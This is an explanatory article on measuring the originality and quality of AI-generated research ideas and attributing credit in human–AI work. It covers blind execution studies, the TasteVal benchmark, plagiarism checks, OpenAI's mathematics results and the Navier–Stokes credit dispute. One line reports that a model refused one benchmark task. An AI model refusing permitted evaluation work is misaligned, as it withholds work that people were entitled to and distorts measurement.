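The largest study of research ideas held execution fixed by random assignment. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started from ideas they had collected for an earlier study, in which 49 researchers and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects on language models. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the system's ideas as significantly more novel, but they had read only proposals, so nobody knew whether the ideas worked.

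For the follow-up, 43 researchers chose topics they knew, and each received a random idea on one of those topics without learning whether a person or the model had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper on the results, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind, and each project received four or five reviews.

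The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, for the four qualities that reviewers rated both before and after execution.

| Quality | Human ideas: before → after | Model ideas: before → after | p-value, difference in drops | p-value, final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 | 0.586 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
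| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 | 0.266 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 | 0.175 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on every measure. They also finished lower on every measure, but none of those final differences was significant. On the overall score, the model's ideas started 0.79 points ahead and finished 0.56 points behind, so their score fell by 1.35 points more. The final difference of 0.56 points was harder to detect, with only 43 ideas that varied widely in quality.

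Another reason, according to Si and colleagues, is that subtracting an idea's earlier score removes the variation in quality between ideas. This works only if the proposals that reviewers liked also tended to become good projects. When the earlier and later scores vary equally, subtraction reduces the noise only if their correlation is above 0.5. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations, and a moderately negative one for the excitement scores of the model's ideas. The difference in drops therefore probably reached significance mainly because the model's ideas started with higher scores.

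The difference in drops shows that reviewers had overrated the model's proposals relative to the human ones, but the final scores leave open whether human framings led to better projects. When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything but novelty. However, reviews of the same paper all reflect its strengths and weaknesses, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Si and colleagues say they could not confirm their prediction of a difference in final scores.

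Si and colleagues' analysis of the reviews suggests why the proposals had looked so good. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see whether it did, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. One of the model's ideas was to have language models play roles from different cultures. The proposal promised that native speakers would rate the outputs, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The executor used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Executors made this kind of replacement for six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones. The drops in score still differed significantly between model and human ideas without those six, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the result.

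In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) found a similar weakness in judging ideas from text alone. They took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and compared them with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the pairs.

Random assignment seems to have kept execution reasonably equal. Reviewers rated the projects as almost equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for the model's), and the average code quality was identical. However, executors spent longer on the human ideas, 113 hours against 94. The extra time could have favored the human ideas, or those ideas could have needed more work.

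Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so we can learn little from these scores about the models of late 2026. All the ideas were also about prompting techniques, which Si and colleagues chose because researchers could test them cheaply. No one seems to have repeated the study with human executors and a newer model. The labor is an obvious obstacle, since the 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of skilled work.

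The closest successor, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the human executors with software. Models proposed ways to improve two training procedures, one for teaching a small model mathematics and the other for training a small language model quickly. In one comparison, GPT-5 implemented 50 ideas from each model. Even the open-weight model Qwen3-235B had an idea that raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0 to 50.2 percent. That figure is the best of 50 results, picked after the experimenters had seen them all, so it is subject to considerable selection bias. The comparison included no human ideas, so it can't show whether newer models have caught up with people.

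### TasteVal gives every researcher the same coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) also uses a model as the executor, but includes people among the sources of ideas. It is designed to measure research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as skill in picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, though it covers only the last two. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. They have not released the tasks, to keep solutions out of future training data.

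In each task, the tested model acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second model, the Coder (always Claude Opus 4.8), implements it and reports the results. The Coder must not interpret the results or suggest what to try next, and the Researcher never sees its code. The Researcher keeps designing experiments until it has used 40 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI models. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same Coder, which was not told whether a person or a model was instructing it. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

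The main score, the compute multiplier, compares how much processor time the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert's final result took 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. When the model's final result is worse than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final result instead. For example, if the model took 40 hours to reach that result and the expert took 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

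This direct comparison can't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare recent models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result to the human scale. The best of the 20 models in their main comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and results vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but restricting the comparison to the other seven gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25. The next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also have estimates above 1, but their intervals include 1. Multipliers have risen quickly since December 2025.

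Opus 5.5 was much faster than the experts, but its final results were not much better. It finished at 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. This is a demanding comparison because it sets a model's typical run against the best human attempt at each task. The experts may also have been better at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

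Splitting the work between two models might have hidden some of the Researcher's ability, since people often get ideas from looking at their own code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it instructed the Coder, a ratio of 1.05. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the result rules out a very large loss but not a moderate one. They also tested only one model, which was instructing another copy of itself, so a Researcher with a different style might lose more from the split.

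#### Nobody invented anything

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked how original the solutions were. They took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and put each one in one of four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings
- Composed: a new combination of published components
- Modified: a published component with a changed structure
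- Invented: at least one structural component that is not in the literature

None of the 540 submissions was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, which included failed and rejected proposals. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in runs with higher multipliers.

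Neither the models nor the experts invented anything. The human submissions were 20 percent Tuned, 72 percent Composed and 8 percent Modified, so the tasks can't show whether experts are better than models at invention. Combining known methods may be the sensible strategy with 40 hours of processor time and a clear score to improve. The criteria for Invented may also be too strict for almost any short project to meet. A useful test of invention would need tasks on which at least some experts invent something.

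#### What happens without a stated measure of success

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, the data and usually a score to aim for, so its tasks are specified at about the question level. Jaffe and Sherburn made four of the tasks less defined by hiding how they would score the result, so the Researcher had to decide for itself what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

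Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The human experts knew the scoring rule, so the lower figures probably underestimate how the models would compare with experts who also lacked it. But the experiment is a good model for studying levels of specification, because it removes one part of what the task supplies while keeping the Coder and the underlying problem the same. Running it with people as well would show whether they cope better than models when part of the framing is missing.

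### Executors are not neutral

All of these comparisons assume that the executor treats every framing alike. This assumption can fail, for example, when the executor repairs a weak idea and the idea's source gets the credit. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-examined the model's 24 original proposals from the execution study by Si and colleagues. They confirmed seven cases in which the proposal left open a choice that defined the method and the executor made that choice. One proposal relied on an "Empathy Quotient" without specifying how to compute it, so the executor had to devise a measure. Another sorted a model's confidence into low, medium and high without specifying the boundaries.

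Seven is probably an undercount, because the screening looked for at most one gap in each proposal. But Ma and colleagues did not examine the human proposals, so the count doesn't show that the model's ideas needed more help. The human ideas may have needed more help with prompt wording, which executors filled in or changed 13 times for the human ideas and 7 times for the model's, according to Si and colleagues' records. Prompt wording can be an important part of the method in a study of prompting techniques.

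An evaluator can forbid repairs, as Jaffe and Sherburn did. In their setup, a monitoring model rejects vague instructions before the Coder sees them, and the Coder returns anything that still lacks key details. This protects the comparison but makes clear writing part of the test. The human experts had an average of 5.6 experiments rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three-quarters of the human rejections were for missing detail. Rejections used no processor time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, so they may not have put the experts at much of a disadvantage. Si and colleagues dropped one project because its idea was too vague to carry out. Excluding such an idea also makes its source look better than it should, because that vagueness is a failure of framing.

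Strict rules against changing an idea can also make the test less like research. Li and Chen reconstructed the history of eight projects and found that in each one, a particular result or paper had prompted the decisive change to the idea. A study that fixes the method in advance doesn't measure how well a source would have revised it. TasteVal does better on this point because the Researcher sees each result before designing the next experiment.

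Certain ideas may also suit certain executors. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the mathematics task of Si, Yang and colleagues, 84 percent of them ran to a valid result. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, only 42 percent did. On the other task, the figures were 90 and 78 percent. Sonnet's ideas may be easier for Sonnet to implement, or GPT-5 may just have been the weaker programmer, since it also completed fewer of its own ideas than Sonnet did of its own. Distinguishing these explanations would require Sonnet to implement GPT-5's ideas, which is the missing cell of the crossed design.

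Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested all four combinations of proposer and implementer, using models in both roles. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.1 proposed ideas for three machine-learning tasks, and each model implemented its own ideas and the other's. For 58 of the 66 ideas, the two implementations' scores differed by no more than a quarter of the usual standard deviation of results on that task. Twenty-five pairs had identical scores.

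This is only partly reassuring. In the larger set of ideas that Bansal and colleagues studied, many changed the score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and two versions of an idea with almost no effect will score about the same whoever implements them. Ideas with exact settings gave the same result with either model, but some open-ended ones, such as adding more data without specifying which, led the two models to run different experiments. Execution is therefore easiest to hold fixed near the plan level, where the source has already made most of the choices. At the topic level, the executor makes so many of these choices that it also shapes the framing.

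### The problem itself stays fixed

Many of these comparisons depend on fixing the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn can count the hours that a person and a model each need because both work toward the same score. They acknowledge that this leaves out the choice of problem. Si and colleagues allowed more choice but still limited their sources to seven topics and to projects that one researcher could finish in three months.

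Suppose an evaluator gives a person and a model only the topic of drug-resistant bacteria in hospitals. The person's question is why the bacteria persist after doctors stop prescribing a drug, and the model's is whether visitors bring them in. The evaluator could hold execution fixed by giving both questions to the same research team. But the two studies would have no outcome in common, and one might fail because its question was harder rather than worse. Even with execution fixed, judges would have to decide which answer was more worth having.

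## Finding out who supplied the idea in joint work

The experiments in the previous section assigned each idea to one source before the work began. In everyday projects, by contrast, a person writes a prompt, reads the answer, suggests a change, runs the model again and keeps the best result. People may then call the result the model's idea, although parts of it could have come from the person, from whoever wrote the surrounding software, or from an earlier paper that nobody cited.

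### Prompts, hints and software

The prompt is easy to overlook because it comes before any visible work. Even a prompt of a few words can matter. For example, GPT-4 wrote better synopses when a novelist supplied the titles.

Hints during the work are harder to trace. In First Proof, a challenge that began in February 2026, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems whose answers they had not published. The rules forbade human mathematical input, but Scientific American reported that several entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues between people and models. OpenAI's attempts also involved prompting that broke the rules, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as explaining that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked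 fruitful. Such a suggestion adds no new mathematics, but the model learns which of its attempts somebody considers promising, and on a hard problem that could help more than a technical hint.

The software around a model can also contribute to its ideas. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes the system that produced the model's ideas in the studies by Si and colleagues. It first searches for papers on a topic and uses them to prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short ideas. It then discards near-duplicates, which leaves about 5 percent, expands the rest into full proposals and ranks them in a tournament. Finally, it removes proposals that look too similar to a published paper. Claude wrote the ideas, but people decided that it should see papers first, how many ideas it should produce and how the system should pick the best ones. Typing the same topic into Claude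 once would probably have produced worse ideas.

Gupta and Pruthi chose this system for their study partly because its prompts are simple. They point out that some other systems use prompts so elaborate that they amount to programs written in English, and these prompts may contain some of the designers' creativity.

### How much selection can add

Suppose that 5 percent of a model's research questions are good and that its attempts are independent. The probability that 20 attempts are all bad is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Someone who always recognizes a good question therefore has about a 64 percent chance of finding one among 20 attempts, even though the model produces one in only 5 percent of attempts. With 59 attempts, the chance rises to 95 percent.

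Real selectors make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are good, and a person accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. They accept 40 good questions and 95 bad ones, so about 30 percent of the accepted questions are good. The person has raised the success rate from the 5 percent expected from random picking to about 30 percent without adding a word to any question.

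The 64 percent figure is too high if the attempts resemble each other, as a single model's attempts often do. When about 95 percent of 4,000 ideas are near-duplicates, the selector has closer to 200 than 4,000 chances of finding a good one.

An evaluator needs to know how many outputs there were and who chose among them, but published work often leaves this out. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail than most. It describes a system that generates whole research papers, and its list of contributions credits one team member with reading and validating many of those papers to select which ones to submit. Judging the system by its submissions therefore also means judging that person's selection.

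*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports a case in which people also edited the result. Researchers used an AI system to help extend a method for training neural networks, checked and revised the manuscript, and submitted it to the ALIFE 2026 conference, which accepted it. They describe the paper as the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool. That description is fair, so the acceptance is weak evidence of what the system could have done alone.

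### Ideas from earlier papers

A model can also get credit for an idea that neither it nor its user originated. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 researchers to treat 50 machine-written research documents as possibly plagiarized and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of the documents with the system described above. Another four were sample proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and the other ten were papers by The AI Scientist, the predecessor of Yamada and colleagues' system.

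The researchers scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and contacted the source papers' authors to check. These authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 percent of the documents. The figure was 36 percent including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

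One of the confirmed cases was a sample proposal from Si and colleagues about estimating how uncertain a language model is. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper, with the parts renamed. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the original study had not noticed, probably because they were rating novelty rather than looking for a source. The study's finding that the model's proposals were more novel than human ones may therefore partly reflect how the reviewers read them.

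The 24 percent figure is seriously limited because all 50 documents were machine-written, so we don't know how many human proposals would fail the same search. Combining known methods is normal in research, as it was for the experts in TasteVal, though a human researcher would usually be expected to cite the sources. Telling the reviewers to expect plagiarism may also have made them too suspicious. The source papers' authors lowered four of the reviewers' scores by two points or more, and the confirmed figures reflect those changes.

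Software did badly at finding the sources. The system's own filter removes only about 1 percent of proposals, and every document with a score of 5 had passed a check of this kind. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were shown a proposal next to its source, each recognized the match about 89 percent of the time. They found the source with an academic search engine only 51 and 69 percent of the time. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may well search better.

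A match doesn't prove that a model copied, since it could have arrived at the same method independently. Access to a source also doesn't prove that the source was enough to produce the answer. Scientific American reported that a nearly identical proof already existed for the ninth problem in First Proof. A sketch of a proof for the first problem had also been on its author's website, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

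### Looking for traces in the finished work

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a finished text shows who contributed to it. They studied 35 student teams, some of which worked with generative AI and some without. Each team wrote a one-page proposal on an assigned research question and revised it a week later, which made 70 proposals in all.

Human reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher overall than the other group's on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.31 to 0.40. That interval doesn't rule out a modest difference. Both kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so easier questions for one group could also have hidden a difference.

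Chen and colleagues then had models read each proposal's question and method and guess which kind of team had written it. They trained one of these models, Qwen3-14B, on 2,000 methods that GPT-4.1 had written for questions from published papers, half with information from the paper and half without it. Because GPT-4.1 wrote both halves, they differed mainly in where the reasoning came from. The best models were right on 47 of the 70 proposals, or about 67 percent. Always guessing the more common kind of team would have been right on 51 percent.

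That is far too unreliable to settle an argument about a particular proposal. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a team had used AI. The students could have thought of the method themselves and used the model to improve the wording, or they could have taken the method from the model and improved the wording themselves.

### Asking the authors

The alternative is to ask the people involved. The Agents4Science conference, held in October 2025, invited papers with an AI system as the main author and required the human co-authors to disclose who did what. The disclosure form, described in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), divides research into four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analyzing the results, and writing. For each stage, the co-authors reported whether people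 or AI did most of the work, and whether that share was 50 to 95 percent or at least 95 percent.

Of the 253 complete submissions, 23.3 percent reported that AI did at least 95 percent of the work at every stage, compared with 14.9 percent of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers tended to involve people more. But 14.9 percent is only about seven papers, and there would have been about eleven if such papers had been accepted at the same rate as the rest. A gap of four papers could easily be chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was also nearly the same among submissions (56.7 percent) and accepted papers (55.3 percent).

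The differences between stages are more relevant to framing. People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. Several authors complained that the models lacked creativity, and one wrote that a model had trouble producing new or complex experimental ideas "beyond the templates it had been given".

These are self-reports from a conference for AI-led research, where authors had a reason to overstate the AI's share. It is also unclear what the percentages measure. If a person thinks of a question in one sentence and a model turns it into ten pages of hypotheses, the model has done more than 95 percent of the writing at the hypothesis stage, but the person has framed the study. The form also has no entry for selection, so an author who ran a system fifty times and submitted the best paper could truthfully report that AI did nearly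 everything.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The question is easier to trace in mathematics, because someone has usually published an open problem long before anyone solves it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

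The model received a single prompt, so nobody could give it hints during the work, but OpenAI could have run that prompt more than once. The model made some progress on about 9 percent of the problems. Mathematicians had formulated the problems and OpenAI had chosen which ones to try, so these were question-level tasks.

At that level, the model did originate approaches. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes its work on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem is whether one algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The version for fractions had remained open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using the right kind of formula. The model's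 proof doesn't need such a definition. Like Kekulé's ring, this is an original approach to a question available to everyone.

Other results seem closer to combination. A paper on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, says its contribution was making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so we can't assume that a single prompt was enough. Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders can't check whether any of the other prompts suggested an approach.

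Choosing the problems was a substantial contribution. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that he solves a problem as part of a broader program, whereas models "don't have broader agendas". Mathematicians pick problems partly for the new techniques a solution might bring. In a declaration described by Scientific American, mathematicians warn that technology companies may instead prefer problems that show off their models.

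### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and a dispute over credit began immediately. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether the speed of a fluid that follows them can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work.

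Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports objections from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been applying a smooth outside force to the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this strategy, and Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else using it. He and Alpöge obtained their Euler result on August 15. On September 3, he says, he heard that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and says he got no answer. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone, but he wants an independent investigation.

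*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI began work on September 1 after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. It later realized that the rumor it was following concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before they made it public. It also says that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result involved no external force. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the forced Euler problem first. It thinks de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out.

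The disagreement is mainly about the approach. The Clay Mathematics Institute posed the question, and its official statement has four versions. OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents, and the versions it solved allow a smooth outside force. The agents therefore didn't need a leak to know that they could use such a force. This only partly answers Buckmaster, because knowing that a method is allowed is much less useful than knowing that it is working for somebody else.

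OpenAI's own account also shows how much its staff did. After the agents solved the Euler problem, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. According to OpenAI, the mathematics in that guidance came from the agents' earlier results, so the staff mainly contributed by deciding which work should continue and what each group should know. The rumor may also have contributed, because a report that someone has solved a famous problem suggests that the problem is worth trying again, even if the report contains nothing about the method.

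### A contribution record and a way to test it

Disputes like this would be easier to settle if people recorded contributions while they worked. A useful record covers five decisions: the topic, the question, the approach, which outputs to keep and when to stop. It should show who made each decision, what they had seen by then and how many alternatives they had. It should also include every prompt, retrieved document and discarded output.

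The record shows what happened but not how much each contribution mattered. An evaluator can find that out by rerunning the work with one human contribution removed or replaced. The table shows how this might work for an invented project on resistant bacteria.

| Decision | Entry in the record | Change for the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The person chose resistant bacteria in hospitals | Supply only "hospital infections" |
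| Question | The person asked why the bacteria persist after doctors stop prescribing the drug | Supply the topic and the ward records, but no question |
| Approach | The model proposed the disinfectant hypothesis after the person asked, "Could cleaning matter?" | Ask instead, "Could anything else matter?" |
| Selection | The person chose this hypothesis from 20 | Choose at random, or have another specialist choose |
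| Decision to stop | The person stopped after the third revision because the plan looked right | Let the model decide when to stop |

A model's answers vary, so each version needs many runs. If the model reaches the disinfectant hypothesis in 12 of 40 runs with the question about cleaning, but in only 2 of 40 with the neutral question, then the person's question accounts for most of the idea, even though the model wrote it down first. The neutral question is a better comparison than no question, because any follow-up gives the model another chance to reach the hypothesis.

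Removing one contribution at a time can be misleading. If the person's hint and a retrieved paper both mention cleaning, the model may still find the hypothesis when either one is missing, and both will look unnecessary. The evaluator also has to remove them together. Testing every combination of five contributions takes 2⁵, or 32, versions, and running each version 40 times takes 1,280 runs. This is affordable for short proposals but not for something like the Navier–Stokes effort, which OpenAI said would have cost a customer about $15 million, according to Live Science.

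The Agents4Science form is much quicker to fill in and allows comparisons across hundreds of papers, but it groups the question with the hypothesis that answers it. Anyone designing a scheme to grade the autonomy of AI-assisted mathematics, such as the one Google DeepMind published in 2026, also has to decide how finely to divide the work. A single grade would not suit the October manuscripts, because the model may have worked out the approach alone but had no part in choosing the problem. Separate grades for the question, approach and selection would avoid this, but only if the graders have a record to work from.

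### What nobody can reconstruct later

Some of this information can't be recovered if nobody saves it at the time. Without the discarded outputs, an evaluator can't tell whether a good idea was typical of the model or one success in a hundred. Missing prompts are just as serious, because an evaluator needs the original wording to rerun the work.

The influence of training data is hard to determine even with perfect records, because nobody can simply delete a document from a trained model, and retraining a large model without it would be extremely expensive. A cheaper test would be to give the problem to a model trained before the document existed. If the older model succeeded, the document wasn't necessary. If it failed, it might just have been a weaker model. This test could therefore clear OpenAI of relying on Buckmaster's drafts, but could not show that it had relied on them.

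A researcher who has read twenty suggestions from a model can't find out what they would have thought of without them, and may misremember one of the suggestions as their own. Another researcher could start from the same point without the model, but would bring different knowledge. The best protection is for the researcher to write down their own ideas before they use the model.

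## Getting dependable ratings from human experts

A good record can show that a model chose the question, but evaluators usually rely on experts in the field to judge whether the question was good. Experts often disagree, though, and their opinion of an idea may depend on how well it was carried out.

### The consensual assessment procedure

Amabile's consensual assessment is the best-known way to turn expert opinion into scores. As Hennessey and colleagues explain it, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

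1. Collect works that people or models made for the same open-ended task.
2. Recruit judges who know the field and have about equal experience of it. They need not be gifted creators themselves. Ordinary adults and children can judge paper collages reliably, while physics calls for a much narrower group.
3. Conceal who made each work, which Sawicki and colleagues list among the method's key rules.
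4. Give each judge the works in a different random order. If everyone reads the same story last, they may all mark it down because they are tired, and this would look like agreement about the story.
5. Have the judges rate creativity alone, without training or a rubric, and compare the works only with each other.
6. For a new kind of task, collect separate ratings of technical quality, and of aesthetic appeal where it applies.
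7. Measure how well the judges agree, and average their ratings if they agree well enough. Then use factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, to check that the creativity scores differ from the technical ones.

*A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reports that researchers interpret these rules very differently. Panels have ranged from two judges to 134, and rating scales from three points to ten. In one data set, each judge seems to have scored over 3,500 responses, far too many to compare with each other. A common recommendation is five to ten judges, and researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.70.

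### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure of agreement between judges, but it can be high even when they often disagree about which items are good. Suppose two judges sort 100 research questions into those worth pursuing and those not. They both accept 5 questions and both reject 85, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90 percent of the questions, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them accepted.

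Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Each judge accepts 10 percent of the questions. Two judges who accepted questions at random at this rate would both accept 1 percent and both reject 81 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

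The intraclass correlation suits ratings on a scale. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the works rather than from the judges or noise. Suppose one judge gives four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and another, who is always two points more generous, gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6. An intraclass correlation for consistency ignores this difference and equals 1. One for absolute agreement includes the variance between the judges, which is 2, along with the variance between the stories, which is 1.67, so it equals 1.67 / (1.67 + 2), or about 0.45.

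If every judge rates every work, a generous judge raises all the scores alike, so consistency between judges is enough. Absolute agreement matters when different judges rate different works, because a story could score well just by being assigned to a generous judge. An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of a single judge or of the panel's average, and the panel figure is usually much higher.

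### What more judges can and cannot fix

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over k judges from the reliability r of one:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single judge's ratings have a reliability of only 0.2, the average of ten such judges' ratings has a reliability of (10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. Averaging helps because the judges' individual quirks tend to cancel out.

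A large panel can be reliable even when its individual members are not. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 205 college students each wrote a science-fiction haiku in ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems. The student panel had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the poets. But when Kaufman and colleagues used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of just ten students, they got 0.58. Applying the same formula to a single judge gives about 0.12 for a student and 0.33 for a poet.

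Low reliability also limits how strongly a rating can correlate with anything else. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, give the rule:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Suppose that framing scores have a reliability of 0.7 and a measure of later success has a reliability of 0.5. The cap on the correlation between them is √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.59, even if good framing is the only thing that leads to success. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then be about half the maximum, so the underlying relationship would be stronger than 0.3 suggests.

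Unreliable ratings don't explain every low correlation. In the haiku study, reliability capped the possible correlation between the two panels at about 0.88, but the students' average ratings correlated with the poets' at only 0.22. As a group, the students rated consistently, but they were rating something other than what the poets considered creative. Sawicki and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which non-experts tended to rate poems from a leading magazine below poems from an online forum for beginners.

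Experts' ratings don't always differ much from novices'. Cseh and Jeffries report that novices' and critics' ratings of films correlated very highly, and that novices' ratings were closer to experts' for short stories than for poetry. Most people have seen many films but read few poems. Hardly anyone outside a research field has read many research proposals, so non-experts are a poor choice for judging them.

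### How well experts agree in practice

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared 60 people with 60 models. Both wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience served as the experts, and five non-experts rated each story in a smaller sample. The non-experts considered the models' stories more creative than the people's. The experts' ratings broadly matched automatic measures, on which people did better for novelty, surprise and diversity. The comparison of people with models is out of date because the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the reliability figures are still useful.

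The Alternate Uses Task asks for much shorter answers. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) compares human originality ratings of such answers with automatic ones, so the comparison depends on the quality of the human ratings. A study of a similar task gives some reason for caution about them. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate the originality of short solutions to engineering and social problems. Their ratings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.47 with scores that other experts had produced earlier.

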